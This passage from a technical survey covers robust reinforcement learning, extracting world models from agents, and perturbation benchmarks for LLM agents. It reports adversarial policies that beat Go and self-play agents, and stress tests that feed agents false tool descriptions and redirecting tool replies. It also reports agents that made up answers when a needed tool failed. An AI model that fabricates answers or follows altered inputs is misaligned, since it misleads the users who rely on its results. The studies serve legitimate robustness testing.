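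The method has worked outside these conditions. Derman and colleagues trained agents on three simple physical tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and then changed physical properties such as gravity. The penalised agents did about as well as agents trained with an explicit worst-case calculation, and each update took roughly a tenth of the time. Both were usually more robust than ordinary agents without being noticeably worse in the original environment.

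A related result concerns maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a widely used approach that pays the agent a bonus for the entropy, or randomness, of its actions. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove two statements of different strength:

- *For uncertain rewards, the equivalence is exact.* The entropy objective equals the worst-case return over a set of reward functions, provided that rewards are finite and the policy gives every action a positive probability. The set depends on the policy.
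- *For uncertain transitions, there is only a lower bound.* Rewards must be positive, the distribution of the next state must have finite entropy, and the agent must train on a more pessimistic reward, (1/T) · log r plus the entropy of the next state, where T is the number of steps.

A developer who trains on r itself therefore gets no guarantee for r when the transitions change. The entropy condition also excludes deterministic physics with continuous positions, where the entropy of the next state is minus infinity.

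The guaranteed set grows as the policy becomes more random, and Eysenbach and Levine stress that only fairly large entropy bonuses make a policy robust. In one experiment, they trained agents to push a puck to a goal on an empty table, then put a barrier in the way. The ordinary policy always used the same route and almost always hit the barrier, while the maximum-entropy policy used many routes and often got past.

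*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that, for any set of reward functions, maximum-entropy training with a suitable reward solves the robust problem over that set. However, this reward is the logarithm of the robust policy's action probabilities, so computing it requires solving the robust problem first.

### A worst-case critic for continuous control

Actor-critic methods train one network, the critic, to estimate the value of actions and another, the actor, to choose them. Soft actor-critic (SAC) adds an entropy bonus. *DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average over next states in the critic's update with the worst case over a KL ball. It computes the worst case with the formula in one unknown, λ, that also makes exact planning with KL balls fast.

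The best λ differs for every state and action, so the method trains another network to predict it. This took less than 2 per cent of the time needed to solve for each λ separately, and the resulting agents were at least as robust. The formula also takes the logarithm of an average over possible next states. A fixed dataset from a continuous environment hardly ever contains the same state and action twice, so a generative model trained on the data supplies several possible next states. The proof that the method converges to the best robust policy assumes finitely many actions, but all the tests use continuous actions.

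Cui and colleagues trained only on data from unperturbed simulators, then tested on five tasks with changed physical parameters, noisy observations or random actions. When the length of a pendulum changed by 20 per cent, their method scored 35 per cent higher than SAC. With a 20 per cent change in the engine power of a lunar lander, it scored 240, while every other method scored below 180. On HalfCheetah, its average stayed above 6,300 as one damping parameter varied by up to 50 per cent, while SAC's fell below 5,950. Their most striking figure, a reward 9.8 times that of SAC, comes from a lander with 30 per cent less engine power. Scores in that task can be zero or negative, and the ratio is so large mostly because SAC's score was close to zero. Cui and colleagues present their main results as curves and do not quantify how much reward their method loses in the unperturbed environment.

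The reason the method works is unclear. In most of these tasks the unperturbed simulator is deterministic, so a KL ball around its true transitions would contain only those transitions. The uncertainty comes from the generative model, which produces a spread of next states for nature to reweight. The gains may therefore depend on useful errors in the model, and the theorem does not explain why those errors should protect against a longer pendulum.

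### Widening the set during training

The choice of radius matters as much for neural networks as for small tables. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal, 2025) uses a target KL radius of 1, which is very large. If the machine's risky action nominally causes a breakdown with probability 0.05, a ball of this size allows that probability to be as high as about 0.55 in every period.

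Training with this fixed radius from the start often lowered agents' scores, even under the perturbations that robust training was supposed to help with. Satheesh and colleagues combined it with three standard learning algorithms (PPO, SAC and DDPG) and tested each combination on four robots, with three kinds of perturbation at five strengths. The agents with a fixed radius scored lower than ordinary agents in at least 50 of the 60 tests with PPO, in 39 with SAC and in 20 with DDPG.

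Their remedy is to begin with a small radius and let the agent's progress determine how fast it grows. The λ in the KL formula measures how much value an agent loses at one step if the radius increases slightly. Summed over the future, this gives the slope of the robust value. After each round of training, the radius ρ changes to

ρ − η · [ γ/(1 − γ) · λ̄ + 2κ(ρ − ρ*) ],

where λ̄ is the average λ, ρ* is the target radius, η is a step size and κ sets the pace. The second term pulls the radius towards the target, and the first holds it back while additional uncertainty would still be costly. The two balance when ρ is below ρ* by γλ̄ / (2κ(1 − γ)), so training can end with a smaller radius than the developer asked for.

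The agents trained in the unperturbed simulator. For the tests, the experimenters added noise to the observations, replaced some actions with random ones, or randomly rescaled the physical parameters. The table shows average scores with SAC for two of the robots.

| Robot and perturbation | Ordinary | Fixed radius | Growing radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, physics within 10% | 8,130 | 8,067 | 8,666 |
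| HalfCheetah, physics within 50% | 2,192 | 2,193 | 2,642 |
| HalfCheetah, weak sensor noise | 1,949 | 1,915 | 2,872 |
| HalfCheetah, strong sensor noise | −294 | −284 | 6 |
| Walker2d, physics within 10% | 4,130 | 4,001 | 5,212 |
| Walker2d, physics within 50% | 849 | 805 | 1,662 |
| Walker2d, weak sensor noise | 2,600 | 1,983 | 4,188 |
| Walker2d, strong sensor noise | 151 | 172 | 108 |

The growing radius ranked first or second among seven methods in 154 of 180 tests, and Satheesh and colleagues put its average advantage over the second-strongest method at 24.1 per cent. But the HalfCheetah agent trained this way still loses 70 per cent of its score when the range of physical changes widens from 10 to 50 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the ordinary agent. Much of its advantage already appears under small perturbations. In the training curves, the method often beats ordinary training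 even without perturbations, which Satheesh and colleagues attribute to better exploration. This improvement is a good reason to use the method, but it also means that a higher score under perturbation is not always evidence of greater robustness.

### Robustness added after training

A developer may not know how much uncertainty to expect until the agent is trained. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, leave the agent's networks unchanged and make the agent more cautious when it acts. Their agents have a learned model that predicts the next state. Before each move, the method simulates several plans in this model and shifts every predicted state, within a chosen radius, in the direction that most lowers the agent's estimated value. It then favours the actions whose estimated value remains highest under these shifts.

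A planner that relies on a learned model tends to exploit the model's mistakes, especially in unfamiliar states. Herremans and colleagues therefore use several models and stop a simulation when the models' predictions differ too much. In a test on Reacher, a simulated arm, adding this safeguard changed the method's performance from worse than the original agent's to better.

The arm and the one-legged robot Hopper were trained without perturbations. They were then tested with changes to the arm's damping and gear ratio and to Hopper's torso mass and friction, separately and in pairs. In every case, the added planning reduced the performance loss. Part of the gain on the arm came from planning itself, because planning without the harmful shifts also helped.

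The unmodified agent remains available, so any loss of performance in the unperturbed environment can be reversed, but the radius still has to be chosen carefully. To tune the method, Herremans and colleagues increased the radius until performance without perturbations collapsed, then made the simulations stop earlier. On Hopper, results were good for radii between 0.045 and 0.075 and worse at 0.12. Planning one Hopper move took 0.09 to 0.15 seconds on the graphics cards they tried, longer than the robot's control step of 0.008 seconds.

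Herremans and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee. A one-step simulation amounts to one application of the robust Bellman operator. In longer simulations, nature minimises the value the agent learned in the unperturbed environment, which may not lead to the worst outcome when further disturbances follow.

### Opponents that training did not find

In nearly all these robot tests, the experimenters drew the changes at random or from a preset range. The results therefore show how well an agent performs on average under changes the experimenters anticipated, and an agent that handles one kind of change may not handle another. For example, the Humanoid agent that Satheesh and colleagues trained with SAC and a growing radius scored 5,078 when a tenth of its actions were random, but only 259 when its physical parameters varied by up to 10 per cent.

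Experiments with games have shown that an agent trained by self-play, meaning by competing against other learning agents like itself, can often lose to an opponent trained specifically to beat it. Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Policies*, used simulated humanoid robots that had learned sports this way. The researchers stopped one player from learning further and trained a new opponent against it. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The new blocker never stood up, but it won 86 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker. Its strange posture on the ground disrupted the runner's behaviour, and hiding the blocker's position from the runner largely removed the effect. Further training taught the runner to beat this blocker, but training another blocker against the retrained runner produced one that won in a different way.

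The same weakness exists in programs that play far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, a leading Go program, at superhuman settings. Amateurs can beat the attacker, but it defeats KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones that KataGo then fails to defend. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng and colleagues, 2024) tests three defences: training on positions from the attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker.

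All the attackers' moves were legal, so the attackers already belonged to the set of opponents that a worst-case player would have to withstand, and a larger uncertainty set would not have helped. Self-play had not found the worst opponent in the set, and the agents' excellent results against the opponents it did find were upper bounds on their robust value. Adversarial training and related methods can make an agent better at handling changes similar to those it has practised or those that experimenters have tested. But they do not guarantee a minimum level of performance even within the range used in training, and outside that range the evidence covers only the particular changes that someone has tried.

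## Studies of the environment models inside language model agents

A robust planner needs a nominal kernel, which gives estimated transition probabilities, and a radius, which limits how wrong they can be. An LLM agent does not provide either, but the planner could use the agent's implicit environment model if someone could extract both from it. For small environments, a recent theorem shows how to do this from the agent's choices alone.

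### Extracting a kernel from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent which succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent sees the true state and does not randomise. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability.

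The proof makes the agent bet on how often a transition will occur. Suppose the driver has to take one road as a signal and then go north ten more times. Signalling north succeeds if at most r of the ten trips find the road clear, and signalling south succeeds otherwise. When p, the chance that a trip finds the road clear, is 0.6, the chance of at most 5 clear trips is 37 per cent and the chance of at most 6 is 62 per cent. The best driver therefore signals south for every r up to 5 and north from 6 onwards. Anyone who sees the signal change at 6 can conclude, without watching any of the trips, that p is between about 0.55 and 0.65.

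In general, the estimate P̂ obtained this way satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.6, δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.073. For an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9), it is at most 0.22, and deeper goals lower both bounds. So the theorem appears to supply both the nominal kernel (P̂) and the radius (the error bound) that a robust planner needs.

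However, someone first has to establish δ by watching the agent attempt such goals in the real environment. An observer who watches all those trips north could simply count the clear ones.

The bound is also weak for rare events. If an accident has a probability of 0.001, the same agent's estimate may be off by almost 0.005, nearly five times the true value. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent need not learn every unlikely transition, but these are often the ones a cautious planner guards against. The theorem also doesn't cover the machine that stays broken, because no action leads back from that state. Finally, it requires goals with more than one step, because an agent can be optimal for goals that must come true immediately even if nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

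In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents on random experience and then recovered the agents' models of the environment. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the recovered models would be accurate. Their average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agent handled well on average. The method can evidently work when the theorem's assumptions fail, at least in an environment this small.

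### Objections to the theorem

The requirement that the agent do well at *every* goal is the easiest to challenge. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect deterministic agent that looks only at the current state will violate any such requirement once the goals are deep enough. One transition that the agent misunderstands can invalidate the bound for all the others, even if most successful runs never use that transition.

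They propose certifying transitions one at a time. For a certified transition, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ · P(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ),

which shrinks with 1/n instead of 1/√n. In their experiment with goals of depth 100, this bound was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the original one. In a maze with 625 states, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay at certified transitions. When it had to fetch a pen and write on paper at uncertified ones, it often got stuck in loops.

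The certificate requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it from a simulator or logs. Lu and colleagues prove that behaviour alone is not enough, because an agent that is incompetent in the real environment can look competent in a wrong model of it. For example, a driver whose signal changes at 4 instead of 6 may be a good driver on a road with p near 0.4 or a mistaken one on a road with p = 0.6. The method of Richens and colleagues recovers an agent's beliefs, true or false, if the agent acts almost optimally according to them. A robust planner could use these beliefs as a nominal model, but the bound would limit only the distance from the beliefs, not from the real environment.

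*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case requirement with a limit on the agent's average regret over the bets, and allows the agent to randomise. The resulting bound on the average error includes a term that is larger than the average regret and remains however deep the goals are. With an average regret of 5 per cent, the bound therefore allows an average error of more than 0.05. The error for any one transition can be much larger, whereas an sa-rectangular set needs a separate limit for each state and action.

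Nayebi argues that low regret need not reveal the kernel when states are hidden, because different hidden dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that the kernel is still recoverable if δ is below ½. The apparent conflict comes from the goals, which Cifuentes defines in terms of the true states. An agent that bets correctly must therefore know the hidden probabilities, even if it never finds out whether it won. He concedes that an agent whose goals concern only observations may not need to know the hidden world. Users of LLM agents usually care about true states, such as whether a payment arrived, but a tester must be able to see those states to score the bets.

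### Knowing how the environment could change

In an earlier theorem, Richens and Everitt (2024, *Robust agents learn causal world models*) assume that an agent finds a policy with regret of at most δ for each change to an individual variable in its environment. For almost all decision problems of the type they study, an approximate causal model, which describes which variables influence which, can be derived from these policies. For small δ, the model's error grows in proportion to δ.

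Suppose traffic jams are common on wet days. An agent that knows only how often rain and jams coincide cannot predict what happens when roadworks cause a jam in dry weather. It needs to know that rain causes jams, not the reverse.

This is closer to robust planning, but a robust planner commits to one policy for all the kernels in the set, while this agent may use a different policy for each change. The theorem also does not cover MDPs, because it assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended the theorem to sequential decisions.

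Richens and colleagues combine the two theorems to show that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. A transition kernel generally does not determine which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. So even a perfectly recovered kernel gives only the centre of an uncertainty set. The set's shape should depend on the causal structure, which determines which probabilities would change together.

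### Good directions from an incoherent map

To test whether a trained network has a coherent model at all, experimenters can use environments whose true structure they know. Checking that the network's next move is legal gives little evidence of such a model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an imagined game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes legal moves in more than 99 per cent of positions.

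The first of two stricter tests, the *compression* test, checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two different histories that lead to the same state. The second, the *distinction* test, uses histories that lead to different states and checks whether the network identifies the continuations that are possible after one but not the other.

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, on turn-by-turn directions through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. One training set contained shortest routes, another shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and the third random walks. They also tested the trained transformers on random detours, replacing each proposed turn with a random legal one with probability 10 per cent.

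| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 100% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

(The legal-turn figures are rounded, and no network was perfect.)

The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the random-walk network's directions contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. Correct directions with errors added at the network's error rate produced a much better map, so occasional errors do not explain these flaws.

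These results are consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues. The networks trained on shortest routes did well on a narrow set of goals, which did not require them to learn the whole map, and failed once the goals changed slightly. The random-walk network's map was also incoherent, but 74 per cent of its routes were still valid when the detour probability was 75 per cent. So an incoherent model doesn't always make an agent fragile, and the variety of the training data seems to matter a great deal.

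The compression failures are the bigger problem for extracting a nominal kernel from a network. If the network predicts different continuations after two histories that lead to the same state, it has no single distribution for that state.

Vafa and colleagues also gave LLMs seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 21 per cent on compression and 56 per cent on distinction. When two sets of clues allowed exactly the same seating arrangements, it often judged different statements possible after each set. The LLMs in this test are several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current LLMs.

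In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how a network handles a new task. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict them accurately, even for unfamiliar solar systems. They then trained it further on a small sample of the gravitational forces behind those orbits. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should easily predict the other forces from such a sample. This one predicted them poorly, and the formula that best described its predictions was nonsensical and changed with the solar systems in the sample. The network had apparently learned separate rules of thumb that were good enough to predict orbits.

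The more recent *World Agent* (2026) tests how well eight LLMs keep track of a whole simulated world. The models must turn the events of a continuing story into correct changes to an explicit world state, and predict how a partly observed world will develop. Every model was weakest at checking causal relations. Scores fell steadily as the benchmark removed ready-made structure from the world, and an agent on the open web gets little such structure.

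### Language models as simulators

One can ask an LLM directly what would happen next, rather than infer a kernel from an agent's choices. In many planning methods, the LLM proposes actions and predicts their results, and a search algorithm compares the predicted futures.

*PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of randomness in such methods. *Environmental uncertainty* is randomness in the world, such as an action that fails one time in five. *LLM uncertainty* is randomness in how a language model generates text, which can produce different answers to the same prompt. If 10 of 100 answers predict that the lights will stay on after a command to turn them off, those 10 may correctly reflect that the command sometimes fails, or they may be errors.

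RAP, an earlier method, samples several predictions from the LLM and keeps the most frequent one. This is the usual remedy for unreliable answers, but it makes it impossible to represent an environment where the same action can have different outcomes. Suppose each action fails independently with probability 0.2 and the LLM predicts failure at exactly that rate. With enough samples, the majority will almost always be "success", so the planner will treat a plan of ten actions as certain to work, although the chance that all ten succeed is 11 per cent.

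Deng and colleagues found that several LLM planning methods did much worse in a block-stacking test when actions failed 20 per cent of the time. They also tested a choice between a certain profit of 0.9 and a 60 per cent chance of a profit of 1. The certain profit is clearly better, but prompting existing methods to consider uncertainty worked poorly even here.

PlanU takes next states from the real environment during its search, not from the LLM, and records the whole distribution of returns for each action. Comparing low percentiles of this distribution would make its planning cautious. But by default PlanU compares averages and adds a bonus for unfamiliar states, which is close to the opposite of robust planning.

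In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) call using LLMs as complete simulators in a search "inefficient and inaccurate". They instead ask the LLM to predict the results only of actions likely to achieve their intended effect, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it. In simulated tabletop tasks, a robot that planned this way earned more reward than one that used the LLM as a full model. But in a test with a perfect simulator, mistakes about which actions were possible led to catastrophic failures when the search budget was fixed.

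Small errors also accumulate over long simulations, as in the simulation lemma. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) recommends measuring how quickly predictions become unusable as the horizon grows. It notes that some reinforcement learning methods already limit simulations to the range where their model is accurate, but that researchers rarely report this range as a result in its own right.

One could also ask the LLM for probabilities and check their calibration. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, outcomes given a probability of 90 per cent happen 90 per cent of the time. Calibration is useful but too weak to set the radius of an uncertainty set, because the set has to contain the right probability for each command and calibration only concerns averages. An LLM might give every command a 90 per cent chance of working, when half the commands always work and the other half work 80 per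 cent of the time. Its forecasts are calibrated over all commands, but for a task that needs ten of the less reliable ones, the forecast is 35 per cent and the true probability of success is 11 per cent.

### Attempting to build an uncertainty set

To build an uncertainty set from an LLM's predictions, a planner would have to choose the states, obtain a nominal distribution for each state and action, and find a radius that covers the errors, all of which are difficult.

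These studies have no agreed list of states to start from. *From Tokens to States* (2026) defines the state as the sequence of tokens (pieces of text) so far, and each transition appends the next token. This makes the transition kernel known and deterministic and moves all uncertainty about the world into the policy, so there is nothing for the agent to be robust against. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), the LLM predicts the next state and the reward as free text, so someone has to decide when two descriptions mean the same thing.

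Deng and colleagues automate the decision about which states to merge. They use a second network to turn each description into a list of numbers, then merge states whose numbers are similar. This correctly merges "the person is right to the table" with "the table is left to the person", but it might also wrongly merge "the file is archived" with "the file is deleted".

The boundaries of an agent's world model are unclear. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) finds that the model's parts are usually spread across prompts, weights, stored documents, tools and controller code. A change to any of these could change the model's predictions.

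Suppose the planner asks an LLM 1,000 times whether the north road will be clear, and 600 answers are yes. The usual formula gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.57 to 0.63 for the probability that the road will be clear. But the answers only sample the LLM's output and contain no new observations of the road. If the true probability is 0.4, asking more times only narrows the interval around the wrong number. Asking several different LLMs may not help much, since they probably learned from many of the same texts. Only comparison with real outcomes can show how large the radius of the uncertainty set should be.

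An LLM that is wrong about what a command does will be wrong in every state where the command is available. Suppose it cannot predict whether "save" overwrites the old version of a file or makes a copy. Half of the agent's jobs require the old version to be kept, and half require it to be removed. An agent that always uses the command will succeed at half the jobs in either case. A rectangular set lets the command's effect differ between states, so the worst case is failure at every job and the guarantee is zero, as it was for the reversible lane. The agent could find out what the command does by trying it once on a spare file.

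Non-rectangular sets are not always better than rectangular ones, because many of them rely on errors partly cancelling. In the earlier example of 100 independent estimates, the ball had a radius of 11.2 standard errors, and the box allowed 3.5 for each estimate. The box is more wasteful, but it is safer when one misconception shifts all the estimates. If each estimate shifts by two standard errors, the truth is 20 standard errors from the centre, which is far outside the ball but inside the box.

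A more modest approach is to model the tools instead of the LLM. An engineer could list a few outcomes for each tool, such as "worked", "no effect", "error message" and "anything else", and estimate their probabilities from logs. The LLM could help draw up the list, including outcomes that are missing from the logs and that some uncertainty sets would therefore rule out. There is some evidence that LLMs can do this. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), an LLM received only unlabelled actions and observations from seven small environments, and inferred that one of them involved a stack of objects and a hand. Its one systematic error was treating the marker of the agent's position as part of the scenery.

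The logs would have to be long. With 20 tools, four outcomes and 1,000 recorded calls per tool, the total-variation radius at 95 per cent confidence is about 0.066. If a task needs 50 successful calls in a row, each with an estimated success rate of 99 per cent, the estimated chance of finishing it is 61 per cent, but the guaranteed chance is only 2 per cent. With 100,000 calls per tool, the guaranteed chance rises to 43 per cent. This calculation assumes that each tool is equally reliable in every context and that its behaviour does not change, so the engineer may have to collect new logs after a software update.

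## Perturbation tests of language model agents

A tester can try an LLM agent in individual environments that an uncertainty set ought to contain, even if nobody has written the set down. A perturbation test changes the instructions, the tools, the tools' replies or the language model itself, and compares the agent's score with its score on the same task under ordinary conditions. A change to the instructions or the tools amounts to a different environment, and the new score estimates the agent's return there. The changes imitate accidents such as outdated documents and failing servers.

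### Damage to one input at a time

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) changed four things that an agent reads: the user's request, the written procedures for the task, the context carried over from earlier work, and the descriptions of the tools. They damaged each in three ways, by removing something the agent needed, adding something irrelevant, or replacing something true with something false. Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, once undamaged and once with each of the twelve combinations of input and damage. The first benchmark, APEX-Agents, contains professional work in banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. The second, Toolathlon, contains long tasks in ordinary software and counts only complete success. One language model wrote the changes, and another checked that the goal was the same and that a solution still existed.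 Where information was missing, a simulated user supplied it if the agent asked.

| Model | APEX-Agents, undamaged → damaged | Toolathlon, undamaged → damaged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 34.0 → 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 32.0 → 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 32.0 → 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 28.0 → 21.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 32.0 → 23.0 |
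| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 16.0 → 7.1 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 → 55.0 | 25.0 → 18.4 |

The averages fell by 22 per cent on APEX-Agents and 26 per cent on Toolathlon. Each model ran each version of a task only once, so some of the individual differences are probably due to chance. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that 22.5 per cent of model-task pairs on Toolathlon had mixed outcomes over repeated runs. If each of those pairs succeeded half the time, chance alone would give a score on 25 tasks a standard error of 4.7 points, which is more than GPT-5.6-Sol lost on Toolathlon. But chance can hardly explain why all twenty scores fell.

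A model's general capability was a poor predictor of how much its score fell under perturbation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on a general capability index, but on APEX-Agents one lost 4 per cent of its score and the other lost 47 per cent. The ten models' ranking on one benchmark was also almost independent of their ranking on the other.

Xu and colleagues measured how much each task's score fell under each of the twelve combinations of input and type of damage, then correlated the drops after correcting for the model and the undamaged score. Different types of damage to the same input tended to lower scores on the same tasks, more so than the same type of damage to different inputs. For example, a task that fails when a tool description is incomplete is also likely to fail when the description is wrong. The correlations were only moderate, and damaging the written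 procedures did the most harm on APEX-Agents, while damaging the user's request did the most on Toolathlon. These results are a reason to give each input its own radius in an agent's uncertainty set and to choose that radius from tests in the intended setting.

It is less clear what the radius should measure, because the size of a change does not predict how much harm it does. In tests with the model Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description (for example, to claim that it reads only certain file types) lowered the success rate by 21 percentage points. Adding a non-existent tool or removing a real one lowered it by 4 or 5 points. Each group has only about 20 tasks, so the first drop is a net loss of four tasks and the others are a loss of one each. Still, the difference is plausible, because a missing tool is easy to notice, whereas a false description leaves the tool working and triggers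 no error message. If the radius counted changed words, some of the most harmful changes would lie close to the centre of the ball.

Xu and colleagues also read all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a damaged task after succeeding at the undamaged one. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and it did not suspect in any of the 30 that someone had altered its inputs. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a false value and carry it through to the answer. The audit covers only failures, so it does not measure how often the agent noticed a problem and recovered.

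### Unreliable tools and unclear users

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, came closer to searching for a worst case. They used logs of real interactions to list common problems: users give vague or contradictory instructions or drift off topic, and tools fail or return truncated or false information. A language model then rewrote users' messages and tools' replies to introduce these problems. The researchers tuned its instructions to lower a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable, then used the same instructions to test 24 models. The table gives success rates in per cent. The all-model figures are simple averages of the published scores.

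| Benchmark | Models | No noise | Tool noise | User noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | All | 64 | 42 | 56 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 81 | 61 | 72 |
| VitaBench (deliveries, shops, travel) | All | 41 | 32 | 33 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 53 | 45 | 45 |
| Search questions | All | 36 | 29 | – |
| | GPT-5.2 | 49 | 37 | – |

Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that agents are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise, but the difference is large only on τ²-bench. It may also reflect how much of each kind of noise was applied, since there is no common unit for comparing a truncated tool reply with a rambling customer. They themselves suggest that the simulated user was hard to control.

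OpenAI's o3, which the paper names as an example of a reference agent, lost the smallest share of its score under tool noise on τ²-bench, falling from 70 to 57 per cent. The other models lost a larger share, although the noise had not been tuned against them. Noise tuned against each model would probably have lowered its score further, so these scores are upper bounds on the models' worst-case performance.

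### Habits from training

Every task in both benchmarks has a solution, which makes failures easier to interpret but leaves out situations where the agent ought to stop. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) included such situations in OpenAgent, a study of how training affects robustness. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to use twelve tools to answer questions about places, telephone numbers, distances and ticket prices. They trained one version by supervised learning on worked examples and another by reinforcement learning. Both became almost perfect with the tools used in training.

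The researchers then changed four things. They made the user's *queries* vaguer or padded them with irrelevant detail. They changed the *actions* by renaming tools or altering what the tools did. They replaced *observations* with errors, empty replies or instructions to use another tool. Finally, they moved the task to a new *domain*, such as registering patients instead of looking up addresses.

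The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three of the hardest tests, and the rate of correct refusals for a fourth. The last column shows results after adding perturbed examples to the supervised training, a remedy that Lv and colleagues propose.

| Test | Before training | After supervised training | With disturbed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description of a familiar tool forbids its use | −29.8 | −50.4 | −4.1 |
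| A tool's reply sends the agent to another tool | −8.5 | −45.3 | −5.3 |
| The tools depend on each other in reverse order | −8.5 | −28.0 | −9.8 |
| A necessary tool fails for good (share of refusals) | 12.2% | 0.2% | 99.6% |

Supervised training made the model more fragile, although the untrained model also had less accuracy to lose. The trained agent relied on tool names it remembered and ignored new descriptions. When a reply redirected it, the agent often acted as if the original call had worked.

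The agent trained by reinforcement learning coped better with misleading names and redirections, but it too did badly when the order of the tools was reversed. When a necessary tool failed permanently, it usually recognised the failure but made up an answer anyway. Lv and colleagues attribute this to training rewards that assume every problem has a solution, so the agent had no practice with problems that lack one.

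The remedy uses three kinds of disturbed example, and each mainly fixed its own type of failure. Examples with unrecoverable errors raised refusals to 99.2 per cent but left the other three losses between 32 and 39 points. Examples with misleading feedback reduced the loss from redirection to 3 points but produced almost no refusals. The success of the full mixture may therefore depend on how well its designers guessed the later tests. They generated the disturbances without using the test variations, but both include redirection to another tool.

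### A game that changes during play

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, used a game on a square grid to test how agents cope with several problems at once while conditions change. The agent must collect three key fragments and leave through a door within about 200 steps. It sees only the 25 squares around it, some of them wrongly, and dangerous squares spread. Conditions shift every 25 steps, the agent may land elsewhere every 50 steps, and its actions become less reliable after 100. Each model played 50 games on each grid size.

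| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

These results show that the game is hard, but not how much of the difficulty comes from the disturbances, because the main experiment has no undisturbed games on the same maps. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka emphasise that the ranking changes with grid size. However, each score is based on 50 games and has a standard error of about 7 points, so most differences among the four best models could be due to chance. The loss of reliability after 100 steps also can't have affected those models' wins much, because they took 23 to 85 steps on average.

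Further experiments varied one disturbance at a time, and some models did better with moderate noise or frequent relocation. Relocation could plausibly help an agent explore. But each score comes from five games, so a single game changes it by 20 points.

### Training in noisy environments

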